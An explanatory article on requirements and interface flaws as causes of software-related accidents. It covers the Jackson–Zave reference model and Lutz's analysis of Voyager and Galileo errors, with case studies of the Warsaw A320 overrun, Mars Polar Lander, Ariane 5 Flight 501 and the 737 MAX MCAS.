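# Requirements and interface flaws as the dominant cause of software-related accidents

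## What separates a requirements flaw, an interface flaw and a coding error?

A coding error is code that departs from its specification. A requirements flaw is an omission or mistake in the specification itself, and an interface flaw arises when two parts of a system are built on different assumptions about each other. Engineers who reviewed the records of NASA's Voyager and Galileo spacecraft, and of later accidents, concluded that dangerous software errors are seldom coding errors and more often one of the other two, although people usually suspect a coding error after an accident. Michael Jackson makes a similar judgement in *Engineering and Software Engineering*. He grants that some failures come from programming errors in the narrowest sense, where a program does not satisfy a given formal specification, but sees good reason to think that most have other causes.

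Testing the claim that requirements and interface flaws are the dominant cause of software-related accidents requires sorting errors into kinds and counting them, and the distinctions between kinds are less obvious than they seem. These distinctions also matter for a proposed safeguard for advanced AI, in which a checker compares each step of a plan with its stated intent, the effect listed for that step in the plan.

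### The world and the machine

Jackson started by distinguishing the world, which is the part of reality the software exists to change, from the machine, which is the computer with its program. In *From Worlds to Machines*, Axel van Lamsweerde explains the distinction with a controller that automatically releases a car's handbrake when the driver wants to leave.

A requirement is a condition that must hold in the world for the system to do its job safely, whether or not anyone wrote it down. For the handbrake, a reasonable requirement is that the brake releases when the driver wants to move off and at no other time. The controller cannot detect what the driver wants. It reads a variable that shows whether the engine has sped up, and it sets another variable that turns the brake on or off. These shared variables make up the interface, the boundary across which the machine and the world (or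 two parts of a system) affect each other. A specification is the written description of what the software must do at that boundary, such as "set the brake control to off when, and only when, the engine variable reads up".

Domain assumptions fill the gap between the requirement and the specification. They are beliefs about hardware, people or surroundings on which a specification depends. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course glossary, distinguishes the three by grammatical mood. Requirements and specifications are wishes about how things should be, while domain assumptions are statements of how things are, with or without the machine. Van Lamsweerde points out that this matters in practice because engineers can negotiate or weaken the wishes but not the facts.

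Everyday usage of "requirement" is looser. Glinz (2020), in *Requirements Engineering I*, counts a documented representation of a need as one meaning of the word, and calls a systematic collection of requirements a "requirements specification". This usage makes it easy to overlook needs that nobody recorded, which are a large part of the problem.

### Two relations, and what a proof of one leaves open

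Jackson and Pamela Zave turned these distinctions into a formal model in a 1997 paper, *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering*. With Carl and Elsa Gunter they condensed it in 2000 into *A Reference Model for Requirements and Specifications*. On requirements, Zave writes of the environment that "it is the only thing". The model needs four letters: P for the program, S for the specification, W for the domain assumptions about the world, and R for the requirement. Two relations connect them:

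P ⇒ S

S ∧ W ⇒ R

The arrow means "guarantees" and ∧ means "and". The program must satisfy its specification, and the specification and the domain assumptions together must guarantee the requirement. If both relations hold and W is true, the running system meets R.

A proof that P ⇒ S involves only the program and the specification, so it would still hold if the requirement R or the world W were different. In the handbrake example, an engineer needs at least three domain assumptions to get from the specification to the requirement: that the variable reads "up" exactly when the engine speeds up, that the engine speeds up exactly when the driver wants to leave, and that the brake releases exactly when the control goes to "off". The second assumption is false because, as van Lamsweerde notes, an engine also speeds up when the air conditioner starts. A program that correctly implements the specification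 would therefore release the brake of a car standing on a hill when someone turns on the air conditioner.

Engineers can also prove S ∧ W ⇒ R separately. In *AutoReq*, Naumchev, Meyer and colleagues (2017) did this with a tool built for proving programs correct. They marked each belief about the environment "assume" and each duty of the machine "assert", and the tool had to prove every assertion, taking the assumptions as given. Applied to an aircraft's landing gear, the method exposed an error in an earlier published treatment of the same problem. But the method cannot establish that W is true, so someone has to check the assumptions against the actual engines, weather and people. Some assumptions are guesses about conditions, such as van Lamsweerde's example that nobody uses a handbrake below minus 50 degrees. Others are expectations about what people will do, which may hold only if someone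 trains them.

### Where each flaw sits

A coding error violates P ⇒ S. The specification is right and the programmer understood it, but the program doesn't follow it. For example, a reversed comparison might keep the brake on when the engine speeds up.

Software with a requirements flaw can meet its specification (P ⇒ S) and still be unsafe, because a needed requirement is missing, wrong or misunderstood, or because an assumption about the world (W) is false. The air conditioner example involves a flaw of this kind.

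An interface flaw is a mismatch between what one part supplies or assumes and what another part expects. In the model, the two parts are designed around incompatible versions of W. Suppose the handbrake team defines "up" as a certain rise above idling speed, but the engine computer, built by another team, reports "up" at a much smaller rise. Each part passes its own tests, but together they release the brake too early. An engineer who combined both teams' assumptions into a single W could also "prove" that the system met any requirement, because anything follows from a contradiction.

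These kinds of flaw are hard to separate in two cases. If two versions of W contradict each other, at least one of them is false, so a strict reader could classify every interface flaw as a requirements flaw. A wrong number in the code is a coding error if the programmer mistyped it, but a requirements flaw if the programmer misread what it was for. Analysts therefore look for the root cause, the human misunderstanding or omission behind an error, as distinct from the place in the program where the error appears.

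### Reliable and safe

Engineers commonly call a defect in a part, program or document a fault, even if it has not yet caused harm. A failure is an event in which a part or system does not do what it should. Specialists disagree about these terms. Ladkin (1996) collected the arguments over two aircraft accidents and found that Peter Mellor, a software safety specialist, used "fault" for anything wrong with a design, while Nancy Leveson, a leading author on system safety, preferred "error". Ladkin himself settled for "problem". A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss under some conditions in its surroundings. A released handbrake in an empty car is a hazard, and whether it leads to an accident depends on the slope of the street.

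Reliability is the tendency of a system to do what its specification demands, while safety is the avoidance of loss. A system can have either one without the other. The controller that releases the brake whenever the air conditioner starts is reliable, because it does what was specified, but it is unsafe. If a controller crashes twice a week and leaves the brake locked, it is unreliable, but the parked car stays where it is. *Notes on Properties Needed in Software Safety Requirements* (Ladkin and Sieker, 2014) argues that software alone is neither safe nor unsafe, since it "just sits there". Only the actions of the hardware it controls can hurt anyone. A loss can therefore come from the interaction of parts that each worked as specified, which engineers call a system accident.

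The stages of testing correspond roughly to the model. Unit testing exercises one module alone against its own specification, with stand-ins for everything around it, so it bears on P ⇒ S. It has little chance of exposing a false W, because the people who build the stand-ins usually share the beliefs of the people who wrote the specification. Integration testing joins the modules and checks whether each can use what the others send, so it is the first stage likely to expose an interface flaw. System testing runs the whole system, on real or simulated hardware, against the requirements, though only in the conditions the testers thought to include. Verification checks whether a product matches its specification, and validation checks whether it does what people need.

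A requirements flaw made at the start of a project can stay hidden until the end, because late tests examine early decisions. Ladkin and Sieker report a rule of thumb that the cost of finding an error grows by a factor of 5 to 10 with each stage of development. Over the four steps from writing requirements to deployment, the cost would grow by a factor of 625 to 10,000. They do not trust these figures, since the result depends on how many stages one counts, but they have little doubt that the cost rises.

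### The Warsaw landing

On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320, landed at Warsaw in heavy rain and ran off the end of the runway. Two of the 70 people aboard died. The official Polish report, which the University of Bielefeld (1996) transcribed, gives the conditions under which the brakes would work.

An A320 slows down with ground spoilers (panels on the wings that destroy lift), thrust reversers on the engines, and wheel brakes. Ground spoilers and reversers are dangerous in the air, so the designers made both depend on a test of whether the aircraft was on the ground. The spoilers would extend only if a weight of at least 6,300 kilograms on each main landing gear had compressed its shock absorber, or if the wheels on both gears were turning faster than 72 knots. The reversers would deploy only if both shock absorbers were compressed. The crew could not override either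 condition.

Other pilots had warned of windshear, a sudden change in the wind, so the crew came in fast. They also banked right against a crosswind. The right gear touched down 770 metres along the runway, and the left gear did not register contact until nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. During those nine seconds the pilots tried to brake and nothing happened. The spoilers and reversers came on within seconds of the left gear registering contact, and the wheel brakes began to work about four seconds after it. The wheel brakes had a separate trigger, which the report describes in two inconsistent ways. The aircraft left the 2,800-metre runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres beyond it.

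The investigators found the aircraft serviceable, and their account contains no sign of a coding error. In the model's terms, R was that the braking devices work once the aircraft is on the runway and stay locked while it flies. S referred only to sensor readings. W had to connect the two by assuming that an aircraft on the runway will press down both shock absorbers or spin the wheels on both sides. That assumption was false for nine seconds at Warsaw. As a modest remedy, Ladkin suggests in *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams* that such specifications put the word "sensed" in front of every variable that stands for something in the world, so that the reader notices the gap between the sensor readings and the world.

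The bank to the right explains only part of the delay. Clive Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, calculated that when the nose wheel came down at 149 knots, the wings were still carrying 49.5 of the aircraft's roughly 59 tonnes. That left 9.3 tonnes on the landing gear, but the two shock absorbers needed about 12.5 between them. Even with the wings level, the brakes would have come on about four seconds late. The wheel-speed condition also failed, because the tyres were sliding on a film of water and did not spin up.

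Leyman also estimated what would have prevented the overrun. A different test, satisfied by one main wheel and the nose wheel, would by itself have cut the stopping distance from 3,160 metres to 2,745, just short enough for the runway. Keeping to the speed and tailwind limits in Lufthansa's manual would have cut it to 2,225, partly because a slower aircraft would have pressed down both shock absorbers. The University of Bielefeld's *The A320 Accident in Warsaw* records that Leyman had been responsible for the A320's landing gear at British Aerospace. He had some reason to defend the design, but he criticised it. By his figures, the braking logic worked at up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed. Lufthansa's manual allowed pilots to add 20 knots, and Airbus's allowed 15. Lufthansa's procedure therefore left a margin of three knots for gusts, in winds that might reach 30 knots. This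 mismatch between the manual and the braking logic comes close to an interface flaw.

People who knew the Warsaw accident well classified it differently. The Polish investigators named the crew's decisions as the cause and listed the braking design and gaps in the operating manual as contributing factors. Ladkin suggested a requirements failure. Leyman objected to calling every undesirable behaviour a design fault, because no designer can provide for every departure from an aircraft's limits, and the tailwind that day was well over the permitted 10 knots. Mellor doubted it was worth asking whether the fault lay in software or hardware, because a switch that closed under a lighter load would have helped as much as new code. A study that allows only one cause per accident could put Warsaw under any of these headings, depending on who classified it.

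## What did the study of Voyager and Galileo software find?

Robyn Lutz, a computer scientist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and Iowa State University, recorded causes at three levels instead of choosing a single cause for each error. Her study, *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical, Embedded Systems*, appeared in January 1993 in the proceedings of a symposium on requirements engineering. It covered 387 software errors from Voyager, a pair of probes that left for the outer planets in 1977, and Galileo, which left for Jupiter in 1989. Engineers had found all of the errors late in development, during integration and system testing, and Lutz wanted to know why so many dangerous ones had survived that long.

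She counted an error as safety-related if it had "potentially significant or catastrophic effects". Neither spacecraft carried people, so these effects were mainly damage to the mission. By this criterion, 87 of the Voyager errors and 122 of the Galileo errors were safety-related, a total of 209 out of 387, or 54%. Because the category includes more than half of all the errors, it covers much more than near-disasters.

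### Three whys

Adrian Colyer (2017), in a summary with the same title, describes Lutz's method as a "3 whys" process. The first step is to identify the program fault, the documented software error. The second is to find the human error that produced the fault, such as misreading an interface specification. Lutz calls this human error the root cause. The third is to find the flaw in the development process that made the human error more likely, such as poor communication between two teams.

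In the handbrake example, suppose the controller takes the driver to be leaving once the engine reaches a certain speed, and that speed is set too low. The program fault is the wrong number. The root cause might be that the programmer did not know how fast the engine idles with the air conditioner on. The process flaw might be that the engine team never wrote this down for the software team. Correcting only the number would fix this controller but leave the next one exposed to the same mistake.

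Lutz sorted the safety-related program faults into four main types. The table gives an invented handbrake example of each, along with the human error she most often found behind faults of that type.

| Program fault | What is wrong | Handbrake illustration | Most common human error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | The software performs a function incorrectly | The controller releases the brake when it should hold it | Misunderstanding the requirements |
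| Operating | The software omits an operation it needs | The controller never checks whether an engine reading is physically possible | Misunderstanding the requirements |
| Conditional | A condition or limit has the wrong value | The engine speed that counts as "up" is too low | Misunderstanding the requirements |
| Interface | The software interacts incorrectly with another component | The controller expects revolutions per minute and receives revolutions per second | Miscommunication between teams |

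According to Colyer, behavioural faults accounted for 52% of the issues on Voyager and 47% on Galileo. The operating faults often involved a missing "reasonableness check", a test of whether incoming data could be right.

Conditional faults, in which a limit or condition was wrong, were more likely than the average error to threaten the mission. Of these faults, 73% were safety-related, compared with 54% of all the errors. A likely reason is that software uses such values to decide when to act, so a small numerical mistake can trigger an action at the wrong moment or prevent a necessary one. Lutz concluded that specifications need to give correct values for any data used in control decisions.

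### From wrong behaviour to wrong requirements

Lutz's main finding is that the root causes of the safety-related errors were most commonly gaps between the documented requirements and those the spacecraft actually needed, and misunderstandings of the software's interface with the rest of the system. People who cite the study often fail to distinguish these root causes from the program faults they led to. In many cases the software did not follow its functional requirements, so an engineer who looked only at the program fault could reasonably have filed it as a coding error.

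For behavioural, operating and conditional faults, the primary cause was a failure to recognise or understand the requirements. Lutz found that missing requirements played a part in nearly half of the safety-related errors of this kind. The share is smaller among all 209 safety-related errors, which include errors with other root causes, such as the miscommunication behind most interface faults.

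In the rest of the group, someone had presumably identified the requirement, but people wrote it poorly or misread it. Comparing a program with its specification cannot reveal a missing requirement, but if the programmer misread a correct specification, a second person who reads it correctly might notice the error.

The meaning of the finding also depends on how "requirements flaw" is defined. If the term includes misunderstandings, as it does here, the whole group counts. A stricter reader might call misreading a correct document a programmer's error, and would then attribute fewer of the errors to requirements. Lutz's data do not show which definition is better, but the broad one makes it easier to support a claim that most dangerous errors are "requirements errors."

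The most common process flaw behind the functional faults (the behavioural, operating and conditional ones) was that nobody had identified the requirement. Safety-related functional faults were more than twice as likely as the others to stem from imprecise or unsystematic specifications.

### Why the interface faults came from between teams

Lutz traced the safety-related interface faults "overwhelmingly" to miscommunication between a development team and other groups, and rarely to miscommunication within a team. Often the miscommunication was between software developers and systems engineers. Systems engineers work on the whole spacecraft, including how its hardware and software fit together, so they tend to know things about a program's environment that its developers do not.

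The most common process flaw behind these faults was that engineers had not adequately identified or understood the interfaces. Some hardware behaviour was undocumented, hardware and software teams communicated poorly, and some interface specifications were never written down or never reached the people who needed them. Developers therefore had to make their own assumptions about the software's operating environment.

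Members of one team can correct each other's assumptions as they work, because they share documents and see the same code. Two teams can work for months without learning that they understand the interface differently, even if each team's understanding is consistent. Changes make this worse because, as Lutz observed, a change that seems to concern only one team or component frequently affects others later. The team making the change may see no reason to announce it, and the other team has no reason to ask about it.

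Better communication would not have prevented every error, because nobody had some of the missing knowledge when the teams wrote their specifications. Lutz drew on Nancy Leveson's list of assumptions that are often false for control systems. They include the assumptions that the software specification is correct, that engineers can realistically predict the environment in which the software will run, including transients (brief disturbances such as a voltage spike), and that they can anticipate and specify the right behaviour for every possible circumstance.

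### Dangerous errors and ordinary ones

Someone could object that an analyst who asks "why" often enough can trace almost any error to a flaw in the process. A mistyped number may have been missed because the review was rushed, and the review may have been rushed because the schedule was unrealistic. An analyst who expects to find problems in the requirements can also keep asking until they find one.

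Lutz's comparison with the other 178 errors partly addresses this objection. Safety-related errors came more often from inadequate requirements, while the other errors more commonly involved inadequacies in the design phase, when engineers decide how the software will meet its requirements. If the method simply traced every error back to the requirements, the two groups should have looked alike. The comparison is weaker evidence if the analyst knew which errors were safety-related while looking for their causes, since that knowledge could have influenced the judgement.

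An earlier study, which did not single out dangerous errors, found similar causes. According to Geoff Cramer's (2022) review of *A case history analysis of software error cause-effect relationships*, Takeshi Nakajo and Hitoshi Kume analysed about 700 errors in four commercial measurement and control products. They also worked back from the failure to the program fault, then to the human error and the flaw in the way people worked. They identified four main ways errors arose. Two involved misunderstandings of hardware or software interfaces, and two involved misunderstandings of what the system or one of its modules was supposed to do.

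This makes it less likely that Lutz's pattern was limited to spacecraft. But it also suggests that such misunderstandings are a common source of software errors, so finding them behind dangerous errors is less surprising. Lutz's claim that the dangerous errors differ from the rest depends on her own comparison, and Nakajo and Kume's results do not test it.

Their study also gives a reason to treat the two kinds of flaw separately. They evaluated structured analysis and structured design, methods in which engineers break a system into modules and lay out the connections between them before writing code. According to Cramer, these methods reduced misunderstandings about interfaces but not about function. A plausible explanation is that a diagram of connections makes people agree on what passes between two modules, but the diagram can be consistent even if the system it describes does the wrong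 job.

### What the sample contains

Both projects Lutz studied came from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. If teams there were unusually poor at telling each other about changes, or unusually good at writing code, the results would partly reflect the laboratory. Spacecraft also combine specialised hardware with software written for it, which creates many new interfaces that engineers can misunderstand. Agreement between Voyager and Galileo is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between projects from two unrelated organisations would be.

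Engineers found all 387 errors before launch, so none of them caused an accident, and Colyer points out that one could take this as a sign that the development process worked. "Safety-related" describes what an error might have done in flight, not an effect that anyone observed. The sample excludes errors that survived system testing, the only ones that could cause a loss in space. It also excludes errors that earlier tests had already removed, which probably included many coding errors. In *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, Lutz and Ines Carmen Mikulski later studied changes to the requirements of seven spacecraft already in flight.

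## How does a missing requirement lead to an accident?

A software error probably destroyed NASA's Mars Polar Lander. Unlike the errors in Lutz's sample, this one had survived system testing. The spacecraft went silent as planned before entering the Martian atmosphere on 3 December 1999 and never made contact again. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) managed the mission, and Lockheed Martin Astronautics built the lander. A review board concluded in JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) that the software had most probably shut down the descent engines 40 metres above the ground because it had stored a false touchdown signal about a minute earlier.

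Nobody has confirmed that the lander's engines shut down early. The lander sent no data during its descent, because the project had decided to spend nothing on equipment that did not directly help it land, so the board worked from designs, tests and interviews. It considered 33 ways the lander could have failed and rated seven plausible, including a loss of control and a landing site the lander could not survive. It called the evidence for an early engine shutdown compelling, but could not rule out the other six.

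The wreck might have settled the matter, and in 2005 researchers thought they had found it in pictures taken from orbit. JPL's *Mars Polar Lander NOT Found* (2005) withdrew the claim a few months later. The supposed parachute was the sunlit slope of a small hill, and the supposed lander was noise in a single pixel. Scientific American's *Mars Polar Lander wreck may be hidden in plain sight* describes a later search with a camera that resolves about 25 centimetres per pixel.

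### The clause that went missing

Each of the lander's three legs carried a magnetic sensor that signalled when the leg touched the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of contact, or they might tip the lander over, so the first leg to register contact would trigger the shutdown. The sensors also tended to give a brief false signal when the legs sprang open, about 1,500 metres up, while the lander still hung from its parachute. In Jackson and Zave's terms, the requirement was that the engines stop at touchdown and not before.

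Systems engineers wrote three requirements for touchdown sensing, and other people transferred them to the flight software specification. The table, condensed from a comparison by JPL, shows what ended up in the specification.

| System requirement | Counterpart in the software specification |
|---|---|
| Read the sensors 100 times a second, starting before the lander enters the atmosphere | Check each sensor 100 times a second during entry, descent and landing |
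| Do not use the sensor data until 12 metres above the surface (later 40 metres) | None |
| Test each sensor before using its data, and ignore any that seems to have failed | When touchdown detection is enabled, mark as bad any sensor that indicates touchdown on two consecutive readings |
| Decide that the lander has touched down from two consecutive readings of one sensor | Generate the landing event from two consecutive readings of any good sensor |

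The missing clause was that use of the data "shall not begin until 12 meters above the surface". It was meant to protect the lander against failed sensors and brief false signals, but even the original document did not include that explanation, so someone copying the requirements had little reason to think this clause mattered more than the others.

### From the legs to the ground

Suppose a reviewer had only the software specification and the program, and had to approve or reject each thing the program did.

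The program began reading the sensors about 12 minutes before the lander was due to reach 40 metres. The specification called for readings throughout the descent, so the reviewer would approve the early start. The engineers wanted to keep the processor's workload constant because sudden changes in it had caused trouble on other missions. JPL later concluded that it would have been better not to read the sensors above 40 metres, since the false signals would have ended before the lander reached that height.

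The legs finished opening 4 minutes and 13 seconds after entry. If a sensor gave a false signal on two consecutive readings, the program set a flag for that leg to "true", meaning that the leg had touched down. This also met the specification, which required two consecutive readings as evidence of touchdown but omitted the fact that the legs could produce such readings by opening.

A false signal set the flag if it lasted long enough to appear in two readings in a row. Readings came 10 milliseconds apart, so a signal of 20 milliseconds or more always set the flag, and one shorter than 10 never did. If a signal could start at any point between readings, one lasting 12 milliseconds had a 20% chance of setting the flag, and one lasting 16 had a 60% chance. After the loss, engineers twice opened the legs of a sister craft, intended for a 2001 mission, in a cold vacuum chamber. The longest signal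 lasted 26.5 milliseconds in the first test and 25 in the second, so either test would have set at least one flag. The board thought it almost certain that at least one of the lost lander's three legs had also set a flag.

The false signal then ended and the sensor went back to reading "no touchdown", but the flag stayed at "true" because the program had no instruction to reset it. The specification did not call for one, so the reviewer would have had no grounds to object, although an alert reviewer might have asked how long a touchdown reading was supposed to remain valid.

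At 40 metres, about a minute after the legs had opened, the program checked the sensors and would have rejected any that was signalling touchdown. The sensor that had given the false signal was now working correctly, so it passed, as the specification required. Engineers had tested this check before launch with a sensor stuck permanently on. The program ignored that sensor and shut down the engines at the right time, which gave them some confidence in the software. But the check could not catch a working sensor that had briefly given a false signal earlier, which made such a sensor more dangerous than a permanently broken one.

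The flag was now "true", the sensor was "good", and touchdown detection was enabled, so the program shut down the engines. The reviewer could still approve this behavior, because the shutdown was based on two consecutive readings from a good sensor. The readings were about a minute old, but the specification set no age limit.

The lander was descending at about 13 metres a second. Falling 40 metres under Martian gravity, about three-eighths of Earth's, would have increased its speed to roughly 22 metres a second at impact, compared with the 2.4 metres a second the engineers had planned for.

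Restoring the missing clause might not have been enough. It prohibited the "use" of sensor data above 40 metres, and a reviewer could have argued that the program only stored the data above that height. According to JPL, a test of the clause could have caught the error, but a unit test would have caught it if the specification had required protection from false signals when the legs opened. Testers know what to simulate when a requirement names the hazard.

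### Why the reviews and tests did not catch it

Some people on the project had the missing information. A test of the leg mechanism on 16 June 1997 showed the false signals. Two weeks later, software engineers reviewed the touchdown code line by line but did not discuss the false signals. The engineer responsible for the sensors, who probably knew about them, did not attend. JPL suggests that the mechanical engineers may not have told the software team about their results in time, and that the software team may not have told them how the program would use the sensors. Many staff were working 60 hours a week, and the board thought that overwork and thin staffing had led communication between groups to break down.

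A test of the whole spacecraft on 4 June 1998 should have made up for this. Technicians opened the legs with the touchdown software running, but they had wired the sensors wrongly because of an error in a drawing, so no signals reached the software. They corrected the wiring and confirmed that pushing on the footpads produced a touchdown signal. They did not open the legs again, so the test did not show how the software would respond to signals from the sensors during leg opening.

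Specialists had one more chance to find the flaw shortly before the landing. NASA had lost another spacecraft, Mars Climate Orbiter, in September 1999 because of a mismatch of units, and JPL assembled more than 50 senior experts to look for ways the lander might fail. They used a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from a disaster to the events that could cause it, and included a premature touchdown signal. Lockheed Martin described the software's design and testing to them, and JPL records that they had no concerns afterwards. The experts had identified the right hazard, but they relied on a description of the protection against it, and the software did not behave as its designers intended.

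A test on the 2001 lander revealed the flaw by chance. An engineer pressed the touchdown simulation button too early and released it when he noticed his mistake, but the engines still shut down prematurely. Adding one line of code to reset the flag fixed the problem.

The same lander had another software error, but JPL traced this one to the design rather than the requirements. The requirements resembled those of earlier missions. If the radio receiver in use failed, the program was supposed to switch to a backup after a set time without commands. But after landing, it would not start the countdown until it had received a command, which a failed receiver could not deliver. Reviewers missed this error too, although they could have found it by comparing the program with its requirements and asking the right questions.

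### Ariane 5: an assumption from another rocket

Ariane 5, a European rocket, broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight sequence on 4 June 1996. Engineers recovered the equipment that had failed and reproduced the failure in simulation, so the sequence of technical events is much more certain than that of Mars Polar Lander. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996) gives the official inquiry board's account.

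Ariane 5 had two inertial reference units, one active and one running as a backup, which used gyroscopes and accelerometers to work out the rocket's position and movement. Their software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, including a function that aligned the unit before launch. On Ariane 4, this function kept running for a while after lift-off so that, if controllers halted the countdown in its last seconds, they could restart it without a new alignment lasting 45 minutes or more. They had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 was prepared for launch differently and didn't need the feature, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would have software in common. Leveson's *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* adds that the feature had been useful on Ariane 4 but never strictly required.

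The function calculated a value called the horizontal bias, which depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity. It then converted this value from a 64-bit number into a 16-bit signed integer, which has a maximum of 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the value exceeded this maximum, and the conversion caused an error.

Engineers had found seven variables that could cause such an error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected because they believed these values were either physically limited or well within a safe margin, and partly to keep the computer's workload below 80%. Their belief was correct for the horizontal bias on Ariane 4. Lions found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse the unprotected variables. The project partners had also agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory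 out of the units' requirements and specification.

A reviewer could not have calculated the new value from that specification. The next step would also have passed review, because the specification required a unit to report any such error, save its data and shut down its processor. The backup unit shut down first. The active unit failed about a twentieth of a second later for the same reason and sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the rocket turned so sharply that it broke apart.

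Shutting down a faulty unit makes sense if faults are random. If each of two units has a one in a thousand chance of failing on a given flight, independently of the other, both will fail about once in a million flights. But two units with identical software and the same input will hit the same error at the same time, so the second adds no protection against it. Lions traced the shutdown rule to the Ariane programme's habit of planning only for random hardware failures.

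Similarly, each level of testing relied on another to cover the Ariane 5 trajectory. The manufacturer tested the units thoroughly, but not with this trajectory, because it was not in the specification. For simulations of the complete flight, engineers replaced the real units with software models. They decided this in 1992, partly because they expected that tests of the individual units would already have proved them fit for use. The board concluded that engineers could have fed simulated flight signals into the real units, and that doing so would have exposed the fault.

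### What kind of error was it?

The official conclusion was that the loss of guidance resulted from "specification and design errors in the software". Computer scientists have argued about that wording ever since, partly because it determines whose practices need to change.

The programmers followed their instructions. The partners had agreed which variables to protect, and the specification called for the shutdown. But a few more lines of code would have saved the rocket, so there is some truth in the first of the interpretations of the inquiry's report that Nuseibeh collected. On this view, a programming error was clearly to blame because the software mishandled an exception (the signal a program raises when an operation fails).

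Jean-Marc Jézéquel and Bertrand Meyer argued in 1997 that a different choice of programming language would have avoided the problem, according to *The Ariane 5 Failure*, an online guide to the dispute. They favoured "design by contract", in which a module includes explicit conditions for its use, such as a maximum horizontal bias. Ken Garlington, a critic of their article, replied that they had not shown why this would reveal the mistake more reliably than other measures. Ladkin thought their argument fundamentally mistaken but reached a conclusion close to theirs by different reasoning. If the limit had been written down, engineers on the new project could at least have seen what the old code assumed, but someone would still have had to compare it with the Ariane 5 trajectory.

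Gérard Le Lann, a French computer scientist, disagreed sharply with the official inquiry. In *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), he attributed the failure to system engineering, the earlier work of turning the needs of the whole rocket into precise problems for each specialist to solve, rather than to errors in software specification or design. He argued that engineers should have listed every quantity the computers shared with the outside world, including horizontal velocity, and stated the range of values each could take. That range would then have determined the size of the integer. He compared this to proving a theorem for any value of x before applying it to particular values.

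In a later text published by the University of Bielefeld, Le Lann pointed to the alignment function instead. If the function had stopped at lift-off, the oversized value would never have arisen. But a programmer would have needed a correct description of Ariane 5's requirements to know that stopping it was safe. Le Lann had an interest in this conclusion, since his research project had developed a method for proving system designs correct. Still, his argument, unlike the programming diagnosis, explains why competent people working from the documents they had would probably have made the same mistake.

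In Jackson and Zave's model, the loss resulted from a requirements flaw, because the units met their specification but the assumption about the world came from Ariane 4 and was false for Ariane 5. An analyst could record the same loss as a design error under the inquiry board's wording, and it would not count as a software failure at all under Le Lann's.

### The 737 MAX: a hazard assessed in pieces

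The false assumptions about the Boeing 737 MAX concerned people as well as hardware. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people. On both flights, a function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a wrong reading from one sensor.

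Boeing added MCAS because the MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward than on earlier 737s, which changed its handling when the nose was high. MCAS compensated by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. In the original design, it worked only at high speed, and only when both the load on the aircraft and the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air) were high. It could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped the load condition, so a wrong reading from one angle-of-attack sensor could now activate it.

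Boeing's safety assessment rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". US rules do not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, but the "major" rating permitted a design that depended on one sensor. Boeing based the rating on the assumption that pilots would recognise the movement and counter it quickly.

The US National Transportation Safety Board examined that assumption in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing had tested pilots' reactions in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but had not simulated the sensor failure that might trigger MCAS. A false angle-of-attack reading also shakes the control column to warn of a stall and sets off warnings that airspeed and altitude readings disagree. Pilots in the accidents had to work out why the stabiliser was moving while dealing with these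 alarms. A reviewer who checked the simulator test against Boeing's description of the hazard, an unwanted movement of the stabiliser, could reasonably have approved the test.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation regulators from several countries, reported in 2019 that the certification documents had not evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function. Information about MCAS had reached separate groups at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in fragments, which made it hard for officials reviewing one part to see how a larger stabiliser movement, a single sensor and a distracted crew would combine.

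Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found in its 2019 report on the Lion Air crash that the assumptions about pilots agreed with industry guidelines but were wrong. The aircraft's replacement sensor read about 21 degrees too high because of an earlier calibration error. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times, but it could activate again after each correction.

Boeing already had evidence against the assumption. According to the final report of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended MCAS activation and had called the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. The committee found that Boeing had not told the FAA about the test pilot's result. In 2015 a Boeing engineer had also asked colleagues whether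 MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor.

MCAS was one of several causes. The Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, including maintenance and the crew's handling of the emergency. After the Ethiopian investigators published their final report in 2022, the US safety board agreed that MCAS had played a part but objected that the investigators had paid too little attention to the crew's performance. However the blame is divided, the original safety assessment was still flawed, because it had relied on crews to contain the failure.

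### Known, but not to the checkers

Before each of the three losses, someone had information that could have exposed the flaw, but it was missing from the document used for checking. Test engineers had seen the lander's false signals, the Ariane project had the new trajectory, and Boeing had its pilot's reaction time. More careful checking against those documents would not have supplied the missing information.

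The information went missing for different reasons. On Mars Polar Lander, a protective clause in one document was missing from the next, and test results may never have reached the software team. The Ariane partners agreed to leave out the trajectory. Boeing withheld an unfavourable result from the regulator. Copying requirements more carefully might have helped with the lander, but it would not have prevented a deliberate omission or a company's decision to withhold a result.

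The facts that reveal a danger can all be known without anyone having combined them. There is no sign that anyone had calculated the horizontal bias for an Ariane 5 flight. Some people knew the trajectory and others knew the limits of the code, but the danger became visible only when someone put the two together. Hindsight makes that look easier than it was. Lions noted that reviews in a programme of this size successfully deal with "literally thousands of problems and potential failures", and before the accident the reviewers did not know which one to look for.

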